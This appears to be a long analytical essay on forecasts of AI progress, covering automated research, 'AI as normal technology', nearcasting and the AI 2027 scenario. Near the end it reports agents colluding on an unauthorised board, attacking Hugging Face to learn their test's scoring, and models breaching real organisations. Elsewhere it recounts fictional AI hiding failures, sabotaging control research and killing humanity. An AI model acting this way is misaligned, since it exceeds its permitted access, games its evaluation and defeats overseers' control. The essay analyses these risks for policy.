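In July 2026 Anthropic also judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI, and that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. Anthropic has better data than outsiders, but it is judging its own product. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic based its February judgement on automated research mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for its models.

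This evidence counts against the claim that runaway improvement has already begun, but much less against the conservative scenario, which assumes that AI never accelerates its own progress in this way. That scenario would be undermined if AI failed to match people across most kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They think narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, are more likely to accelerate first than the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. AI could then become very good at improving its own scores without changing much for chemists and engineers.

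Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a more dramatic result. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of work in other sectors makes growth explode within six years. However, the simulation starts with software research fully automated, which Anthropic says is not close to happening.

### Grand challenges

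The framing leads MacAskill and Moorhouse to ask what a century of change would bring, and many of the developments they expect are not about AI. They compare this to the Industrial Revolution, most of whose problems were not about steam engines. They call the most important developments grand challenges, meaning those whose handling would greatly affect how well present and future lives go.

Their list includes:

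- AI systems, or people who control them, seizing power
- engineered diseases, swarms of insect-sized drones and much larger nuclear arsenals
- regimes that use loyal machines to keep their values in force indefinitely
- the rights of digital minds, if some AI systems turn out to have experiences
- ownership of asteroids and other star systems
- AI that is extremely good at persuading people
- sharing enormous new wealth

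In Yumuşak's terms, the framing is an agenda. It leads people who work on AI to consider questions about asteroid mining, because a problem that looked a century away might be a decade away.

Critics could object that most of this work can wait. If people build a superintelligence that does what they intend, it can solve the remaining problems, and if they fail, those problems won't matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some challenges, such as nanotechnology, where they see limited value in preparing now because it will probably arrive late. But they think people should start work early in three situations.

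There are three reasons not to leave every challenge for future AI to solve. First, a challenge may arrive before AI can help with it. A general could use moderately capable AI to stage a coup and would then control whatever superintelligence came later. Second, the chance to act may disappear. Before anyone knows who will lead in AI, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share. Third, early work determines who gets AI's help, when they get it and what kind of advice it gives. Civil servants who are not allowed to use the best models in 2026 may be slow to trust them in a crisis.

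MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want chip production and data centres spread across democracies, AI tools for checking arguments and making forecasts, and rules for how AI should act when a president's orders may conflict with the constitution. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has started, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, to help people notice a change that comes in small steps. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to measure the feedback directly as well, because in its model progress can start amplifying itself before any acceleration is visible, and can also be rapid without amplifying itself.

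MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the programme as cheap insurance, worth buying before there are clear signs that it is needed. This is a good argument for research and training, but a weaker one for measures that would be expensive if they proved unnecessary. It therefore helps to ask what each measure is worth if progress speeds up much less than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

### Three times as fast

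A threefold speed-up would give 30 years' worth of progress in a decade, and it is much easier to reach than a tenfold one. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, research effort would have to jump 4.3-fold and then grow by 12 per cent a year, reaching about 13 times the original effort after ten years. If laboratories and equipment did not grow, thinking would have to increase about 40-fold. The harsher formula also gives a three- to fourfold speed-up in the conservative scenario, so threefold is a reasonable case to plan for.

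| | Historical pace | Threefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis | 13 days | 4 days 8 hours | 31 hours |
| Kennedy's time to answer the ultimatum | 3 hours 20 minutes | 67 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Second World War | 6 years | 2 years | 7 months |
| Change during a 15-day notice period | 15 days' worth | 45 days' worth | 150 days' worth |
| Change during a four-year term of office | 4 years' worth | 12 years' worth | 40 years' worth |

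Four days is uncomfortably short, but it is well above the 24 hours that worried Robert Kennedy. A president would face about as much change in one term as three terms now bring, which is hard but not unimaginable. The argument that institutions could not possibly keep up is therefore much weaker, though several of the recommendations did not depend on it.

| Recommendation | What it depends on | At threefold |
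|---|---|---|
| Give officials secure access to AI and train them to use it | AI gives useful advice | Holds, even with no speed-up |
| Stockpile protective equipment and track new diseases | Engineered diseases get easier to make | Holds |
| Stop any small group from controlling an automated army | Machines can replace soldiers | Holds |
| Study what rights digital minds should have | Some AI systems may have experiences | Holds, with more time |
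| Agree now on who may settle other star systems | Settlement could come within decades | Much weaker |
| Start the intelligence explosion earlier to make it less steep | AI rapidly accelerates its own progress | Fails |

Space law is a mixed case. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected a major new agreement by about 2027, and the last one has been in force for nearly 60 years. If change came three times as fast, a treaty that lasted as long would span nearly 180 years' worth of change, so drafting it well would still matter. But governments would have decades to revise the parts about other stars.

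The proposal to start the explosion earlier depends most on the forecast. The idea is that if developers improve algorithms now, there will be less left to improve once AI takes over the research, so progress will be slower at its peak. If no explosion is coming, the policy only makes AI more capable sooner, which is the opposite of what Amodei wants.

A slower pace also makes it harder to leave problems to later AI systems. People would have more time before each challenge arrived, but they might wait longer for a superintelligence that could help. Ordinary governments would have to do more of the work, which strengthens the case for training officials.

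### Fast in some fields, slow in others

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be uneven, with mathematics, computer science and computational biology moving faster than particle physics or drug development. If half of all fields advanced 19 times as fast as before and the other half did not speed up at all, the average speedup would be tenfold, but no field would have sped up tenfold. A software regulator who planned for tenfold progress would be badly unprepared, and a hospital manager who did the same might be preparing for treatments that were still years away.

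The average can also overstate the effect on everyday life. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes much more productive. For example, people don't buy ten times as much food when it gets cheaper, and farming now produces less than 1 per cent of American GDP. If AI made mathematics nearly free, most people would still spend their money on housing and care.

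If progress is uneven, the order of work changes. The most urgent problems would be those where a fast field creates a danger that only a slow one can deal with, and rules for asteroids could wait. For example, AI might design a new pathogen on a computer within days, while a vaccine would still have to go through human trials. Putting protections in place early, as Bostrom's principle recommends, would make sense even if most of science never sped up. People who see AI as a normal technology, which spreads only as fast as organisations can adapt to it, could support the same measures.

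## AI as a normal technology

People compared AI to electricity and steam power long before anyone called it a "normal technology". *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) divides thinking about advanced AI into three perspectives and advises researchers to keep using all of them.

In the superintelligence perspective, one or a few AI agents are far more capable than any person. People who adopt this perspective work on making such an agent safe and on stopping rival developers from cutting corners to build it first. They also ask who should control it afterwards and how to share what it produces, which Dafoe calls "constitution design". In the ecology perspective, there are many kinds of AI systems, some like agents and others like services or corporations. Even if no machine seizes power, competition could do harm by pushing companies and countries to give up whatever slows them down, such as privacy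 or equality. The third perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or computers. It raises questions about wages, monopolies, surveillance and military power, and Dafoe thinks it is closest to how most economists and policy analysts see AI.

The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, the blitzkrieg and climate change, but it is hard to blame any of these on one careless or malicious person. Dafoe calls such dangers structural risks, and thinks the ecology and general-purpose perspectives make them easier to see. He argues that even people who worry only about extinction should study them. Better undersea sensors, for example, could make a country's nuclear forces easier to find and so make a first strike more tempting.

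Dafoe recommends a diverse portfolio because nobody knows which of these dynamics will matter most. A portfolio works well for research, since one person can study monopolies while another studies alignment, but less well for laws, because a government can't both allow and forbid companies to publish their most capable models.

### A description, a prediction and a prescription

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the general-purpose perspective into a distinct worldview. They write that "AI is normal technology" is a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Someone could accept one of these and reject another.

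Narayanan and Kapoor don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. The word has still caused confusion. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a forum post, objects that Narayanan seems to expect AI that chief executives could consult on most of their big decisions. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, expects the phrase to lead to "constructive misinterpretation". In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. They added "normal" to oppose the view that AI is an exception to the usual patterns.

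As a description, the phrase means that AI is a tool people can control, and that its abilities in tests are weak evidence of its effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of law, which is a strength of language models, and is a poor measure of whether they can do a lawyer's job. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

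Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing applications, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the applications. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is an application. Diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and continues as people change how they work.

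### Why they expect slow change

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, because each stage of its development and adoption has its own speed limit. Electric generators similarly took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

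Applications that can hurt people take longer to develop because developers can't let them learn by failing. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they have taken more than two decades to develop because a crash can injure or kill people. In medicine, a widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

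Narayanan and Kapoor say their forecast would hold even if invention sped up without limit. They told readers not to take GPT-5's disappointing release as evidence for their view, and said a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against it either. This is consistent, but it means capability tests can hardly count against the forecast. Their essay does make two predictions about capability that could fail. They expect AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

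Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast conflicts less than it first seems to with MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly measure progress by discoveries and inventions, while Narayanan and Kapoor measure it by their use. For example, AI could discover a hundred useful building materials in a year, and builders could still take thirty years to adopt them.

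### Resilience and policy under uncertainty

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong, rather than nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI. Their example is phishing, where a criminal sends a fake email to steal someone's password. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketing use from a fraudulent one. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely on email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which also work against emails written by people.

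"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that its view of AI may be wrong and considers which policies would still make sense if it were. It rejects compromise as a general answer because some of the policies conflict. Letting anyone download a model increases competition and helps defenders, but would be dangerous if the model could become an uncontrollable superintelligence. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and hinder defenders, and a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it.

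Narayanan and Kapoor also reject choosing policies by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that people with different values could accept and that would do little harm if their assumptions proved false. Their examples include measures to protect democracy, build expertise in government and give early warning of danger. They also recommend "cautiously" pursuing policies such as open models and competing regulators, even though these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

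A policy decision can depend on a probability that nobody has estimated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model brings 10 units of benefit if AI is a normal technology and 190 units of harm if it leads to an uncontrollable superintelligence. Publication is worthwhile only if the chance of the second outcome is below 5 per cent. An official who allows it is acting as if the chance is lower, even if she never estimates it. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that the 190 is as much a guess as the probability. They also tell governments to be ready to change course, but a model can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded it.

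### Exchanging the forecasts

The case for resilience is based on a forecast that AI will spread slowly and that people will be able to control it. The table shows how the main policies would perform if people can control AI and if they cannot.

| Policy | AI stays controllable | An uncontrollable superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps if it starts early enough |
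| Stronger cyber-defence and screening for materials used in bioweapons | Helps | Helps, but may not be enough |
| Open models and competing regulators | Helps | Makes control harder |
| Licences that limit who may build powerful AI | Concentrates power and creates single points of failure | May be necessary |

The first two policies make sense whether or not the forecast is right, so much of the resilience programme would be worth pursuing either way. But resilience depends on society being able to recover after the damage, so it cannot be the only response to a danger that could kill or permanently overpower everyone.

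These policies depend less on how fast AI spreads than on whether people can control it. If AI spread through the economy in five years but stayed under control, officials would have to build their defences faster and help more people who lost their jobs, but they would have little reason to restrict AI to a few companies. Even if hospitals and factories took 40 years to adopt AI, a system could still escape from the company developing it. Slow diffusion therefore does not support the policies of people who fear superintelligence, but it is not a sufficient argument against them either.

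Narayanan and Kapoor write that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other. Their safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, by restricting what a system can reach, monitoring it and stopping it when it misbehaves. In the newsletter, they say that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

### Replies

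In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts only the economic argument for seeing AI as normal. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI as Normal Technology* that he finds the economy consistent with slow change, since American growth has been average, unemployment is below 5 per cent, and employment and wages are rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. But he thinks AI develops dangerous abilities that surprise even its makers, and that this may justify "extraordinary" measures, such as stopping companies from releasing a product.

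Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They base their case against restrictions on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on society's capacity to prepare. They call a measure extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the more justification they think it needs. Their prescription depends on governments investing in resilience, which they admit governments have been reluctant to do. They warn that if this continues, policymakers may be forced into extraordinary measures.

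The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, objects that a great deal depends on recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that improving its own design doesn't let an AI system overcome outside obstacles, such as drug trials or the time it takes to reorganise a company. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Alexander also doubts that people are near the limit of what is possible in forecasting, because evolution did not select early humans for it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability depends on tools, including AI, so better AI also makes human forecasters better.

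Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) calls AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. This conflicts more with the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay than with its content, since they say that nobody can predict AI's social effects three to five years ahead. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the essay is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true. People may want that, but many would also like to believe that AI will soon cure every disease, so the wish is weak evidence either way.

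### What both camps accept

In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, defines "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Both sides agree that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be normal if someone built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

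They disagree about how likely that is. The three AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build it entirely in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, which would slow progress. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Both sides nonetheless thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would have been very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. High test scores therefore don't show which side is right.

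The two camps also agree on many policies. Both think that because nobody has solved alignment, people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep current systems from controlling critical infrastructure on their own. They want independent auditors to examine the most advanced systems during and after training. They also think rapid, secret progress would be dangerous, and want companies to report their systems' capabilities and safety incidents. The statement doesn't resolve the conflict over open models, but it shows that governments can do a lot before they know which forecast is right.

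### The case against "AGI"

Other critics object to the concept of AGI itself. The subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". In an earlier version, the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), internet governance scholar Milton Mueller argues that stories of AI doom contain three connected fallacies: that machines can have a general intelligence like people's, that they have humanlike goals and a drive to preserve themselves, and that superior calculating ability would give them overwhelming power.

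Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent, but they accept that AI's capabilities will likely keep increasing indefinitely. Mueller's first point goes further. If general intelligence in machines makes no sense, nobody can win a race to it and no treaty can use it as a threshold. The way people use the term gives this some support. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, discusses a commentary in *Nature* that declared AGI had already arrived, while other experts think it is decades away. They can disagree this much about the same systems only because they mean different things by AGI.

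Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI has attracted unprecedented investment and political attention despite having no clear definition. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that talk of AGI's arrival makes the industry's current course look inevitable. O'Reilly compares the belief that AGI is imminent to a map that has guided investment and government policy. If that belief is wrong, governments could plan for one dramatic arrival and neglect gradual changes.

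But a machine can be dangerous without general intelligence. An AI agent that can break into a hospital's computers endangers the hospital even if it can do little else. Mueller's critique is therefore stronger against policies that treat AGI as a prize or a deadline than against rules about particular abilities. His second and third points matter more for those rules because they concern what machines would try to do and whether they could succeed.

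### The evidence of 2026

The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, it would take nearly five more years for half of all firms to use AI. This supports the claim of slow diffusion. However, the figures don't show how much each firm uses AI, so a firm that opens a chatbot once a week counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

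Adoption inside AI companies has been much faster. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's claim that its models write most of its code. These companies have the expertise and motivation to change quickly, so their pace is a poor guide to how fast hospitals will adopt AI. But recursive self-improvement would begin in these companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis is most vulnerable there.

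AI's capabilities have also improved quickly. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, was below 1 per cent in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Both camps had thought AI might master this test within a few years, so the result gives little reason to favour either view.

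Evidence about long tasks is harder to reconcile with the joint statement's claim that AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In a post with three colleagues, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. Even so, they said the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help.

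Some evidence also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that donations are a weak test, because people often give to charity willingly. A better test would be whether AI can persuade people to do something that clearly harms them.

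The summer's incidents bear mainly on whether people can control AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

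These incidents provide almost no evidence about diffusion, because the agents did their damage during testing, before any customer had decided to adopt them. This also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The tests could be called deployment, since the companies had given the agents tools and failed to cut off their access to the outside world, but under that definition governments can't leave development alone and concentrate on what customers do with AI.

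Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that ordinary security measures would have prevented the break-ins, as their control argument suggests. That is plausible, especially for the badly configured tests at Anthropic. But two of the companies with the most expertise in AI failed to apply those measures properly, which makes it harder to believe that control is easy in practice. Their failures don't show that control is impossible or that an AI could take over the world.

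The Hugging Face attack also supports part of the case for resilience. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. A policy that relied entirely on developers to monitor their own models would have missed the attack for those four days.

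## Assumptions adopted for analysis: nearcasting and the AI 2027 scenario

Nobody can yet settle which of these forecasts is right, but an analyst can assume one of them and work out what would follow. If she writes "suppose that AI could do all scientific research by next year", she is not claiming that it will. Her conclusion is conditional, so evidence that AI will take longer does not refute it. But if she recommends doing something today, she needs a reason to prepare for that scenario rather than another. That reason is a factual claim, usually that the scenario is fairly likely or that preparation would do unusual good if it happened.

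### Nearcasting

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had trouble deciding which work on AI to support, because many actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another. His *AI Strategy Nearcasting* proposes asking the main strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. By transformative AI he means AI that could dramatically speed up science and technology. He took the name from "nowcasting", in which a forecaster estimates who would win an election if people voted today.

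Karnofsky's central example is Magma, an imaginary company borrowed from an earlier analysis by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year. It trains its models on many kinds of task, and people rate each result with the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. Nobody can see much of what happens inside the models. Magma can also hold a system back for 6 to 24 months without a rival deploying a similar but less safe one.

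Under these assumptions, people reward what they approve of, so a model may learn to win approval by hiding its failures. Good behaviour in tests proves little, because nobody can look inside the model. Magma therefore has to decide how to use its 6 to 24 months. In later pieces, Karnofsky recommends making the human feedback more accurate, testing models in situations unlike their training and using some AI systems to check others. He then asks when Magma should deploy, given that it is unsure how safe its own system is and how close its rivals are.

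Karnofsky did not think events would go quite like this, because a world that still looks like today's a year before transformative AI would have to change very suddenly, and he expected a somewhat slower change. He gave three reasons for using the assumption anyway. It gives analysts a starting point for asking how the real future will differ. Repeating the exercise every few years would show which conclusions still hold. And if transformative AI does come soon, people will have little time to react, so thinking done in advance will be more valuable.

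The third reason can justify an assumption that is probably false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. A year of research now would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if it does, but by only 0.3 points if it arrives later, because other people would have time to do the same work. Preparing for the early case then cuts the risk by an expected 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points, and preparing for the late case by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 points. The early case deserves more attention even though it is only a quarter as likely, but only because research is assumed to be more than four times as useful in that case.

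### What the assumption hides

One commenter complained that the name "nearcasting" felt fake. People who forecast elections and weather can repeatedly check their methods against results, which AI strategists can't do, so the commenter thought the similar name gave the method unearned credibility. The commenter suggested SPARTA instead, for "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis". The criticism of the name is fair, though Karnofsky himself wrote that his feedback loop was neither great nor good. He also conceded that people may be quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, but argued that earlier futurists rarely attached probabilities to their predictions, so we can learn little from their failures about what careful people could do now.

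A more serious problem is that the assumption affects which decisions look important. In the Magma scenario, one company faces one momentous choice about one system. Karnofsky chose this set-up partly because it is easier to picture than a company deciding for the twentieth time in a year whether to release a slightly more dangerous model. A reader who remembers the story but forgets why he told it that way may come to believe that AI will arrive suddenly, when the suddenness was only a by-product of the set-up.

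People can also keep relying on a nearcast's conclusions after its assumptions stop being true. Magma can delay only if it has a large lead or if its nearest rivals are about as cautious as it is. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. A company that planned in 2022 to spend a year on safety tests could no longer rely on its lead and would need cautious rivals. This makes the pledges that Altman and Amodei exchanged in September 2026 more important than anything Magma could do alone. Advice to test for a year is bad when it is separated from these conditions, so an analyst who uses a nearcast should state what would invalidate each recommendation.

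### A story that aims to be right

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is more ambitious because it was meant to describe what its writers thought would happen. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Kokotajlo used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI and leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. According to the project's *About Us*, the writers drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments.

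Kokotajlo also had a forecasting record, having published *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before ChatGPT. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says a reader who didn't notice the date might take it for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years.

In AI 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, comes close to fully automating programming in early 2027. China steals the company's model. Over the next year, AI systems improve themselves until they become superintelligent. OpenBrain's staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, an employee leaks the warnings to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they don't, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down for a few months,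 switch to a safer design and keep control.

In Filan's *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland explains that he and his co-authors tried to describe what they thought most likely on the main points, such as timing and whether governments get involved, and then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely. They thought there was perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance that the AI would develop the particular goals it has in the scenario. They also avoided simply choosing the most likely event for each month. If there is a 3 per cent chance each month of something extraordinary, an ordinary month is always the most likely, yet the chance of at least one extraordinary event in three years is about 67 per cent. A scenario with no extraordinary events would therefore be less realistic than one that includes such an event, even if that particular event never happens.

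Lifland says the authors wrote the second ending mainly because they wanted to know what success would look like and feared that a single ending would make them seem too confident. They also tried to write a version in which humanity could slow down for much longer than a few months, but couldn't make the international politics believable. From this they learned which part of their hopes they couldn't explain, but their failure to write a convincing story is weak evidence about what governments will do.

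### The year in the title

When Lifland began the first draft in January 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027, meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after then. By publication his median was 2028. Lifland's had never been close to 2027. The dates below come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

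| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The title was still defensible because all the authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, or close to it. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 18 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 11 per cent in 2029, with the other 46 per cent spread thinly over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median falls in 2029, and she thinks there is a 72 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027.

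Most readers did not make this distinction. When the authors published new estimates at the end of 2025, the magazine *Inc* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". Nobody had predicted that, and people in the scenario survive until 2030. The *Guardian* and others compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the revision look larger than it was. A few months later the estimates moved the other way, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

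The authors had stated their uncertainty several times in the text, and later added a paragraph about it to the foreword. But the title, the most prominent part of the document, consisted mostly of a date. Lifland says moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. One of the authors has also said it would have been reasonable to push for a date between their different views. A date in between might have drawn fewer readers, but fewer people would have read the scenario as a prediction that things would go wrong in that particular year.

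### Objections to the model

The authors supported the story with numerical forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolates from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. In one version of this method, each doubling of that length takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

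Critics noticed that this curve reaches tasks of any length in under four years, whether AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes or of a billionth of a second. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.65, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. A curve that rises without limit is defensible, since an AI that could do everything a person can do would have no longest task. But the date then depends heavily on the figure of 10 per cent, which the original model treated as certain. Lifland revised the model after the criticism, which moved the median dates for a superhuman coder to 2029 and 2030. The revised model still gave a chance of roughly 25 to 40 per cent that one would exist by the end of 2027.

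The second method starts with a test of AI research skills and adds time for the gaps between doing well on the test and doing the job. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they keep finding new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. Estimates of the gaps vary. Using the same method, Lifland reached a median of 2028, while three forecasters from the company FutureSearch reached 2032, according to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast*. Both ranges ran from the mid-2020s to beyond 2050.

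In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025), a political scientist who studies military technology, argues that such extrapolations create an "illusion of precision". He thinks this suits companies and defence contractors that want to exaggerate the threat, and that it draws attention from duller dangers, such as officers trusting automated systems too much or governments starting wars in the belief that AI will win them. He puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, because he thinks computers don't care about anything and so cannot exercise judgement. That is a bold conclusion to draw from a philosophical premise, and AI can do much of what these scenarios warn about without caring about it. His point about attention does not depend on that conclusion, since defence officials could be preparing for the wrong problems even if AGI had a 20 per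 cent chance of arriving by 2030.

AI 2027's effect on policy is harder to judge. Congressional staff and researchers from leading AI companies have taken part in the tabletop exercises, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, but neither shows that the scenario changed policy. Its effect on individual readers is easier to see. In *Checking in on AI-2027*, a reader calls the scenario the first thing that "viscerally conveyed" how urgent and dangerous AI might be.

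### Grading the predictions

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each quantity, they estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, so a score of 0.5 means progress was half as fast as predicted. The table shows some of the results.

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% (from 72%) | 74.5% |
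| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

AI Futures Project concluded that progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged within each category and then across the categories, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. They preferred averaging by category, even though it made their forecast look less accurate, because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of AI's abilities than the other categories.

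Some scores also depend on the baseline. METR's measure of task length grew 1.04 times as fast as a central forecast from the authors' model but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on their published graph, which contained an error. AI's contribution to the speed of AI research got a low score mainly because a METR study had since led the authors to lower their estimate for early 2025. AI Futures Project explains that, by the end of 2025, they thought AI was helping researchers about as much as they had originally believed it was at the start of the year.

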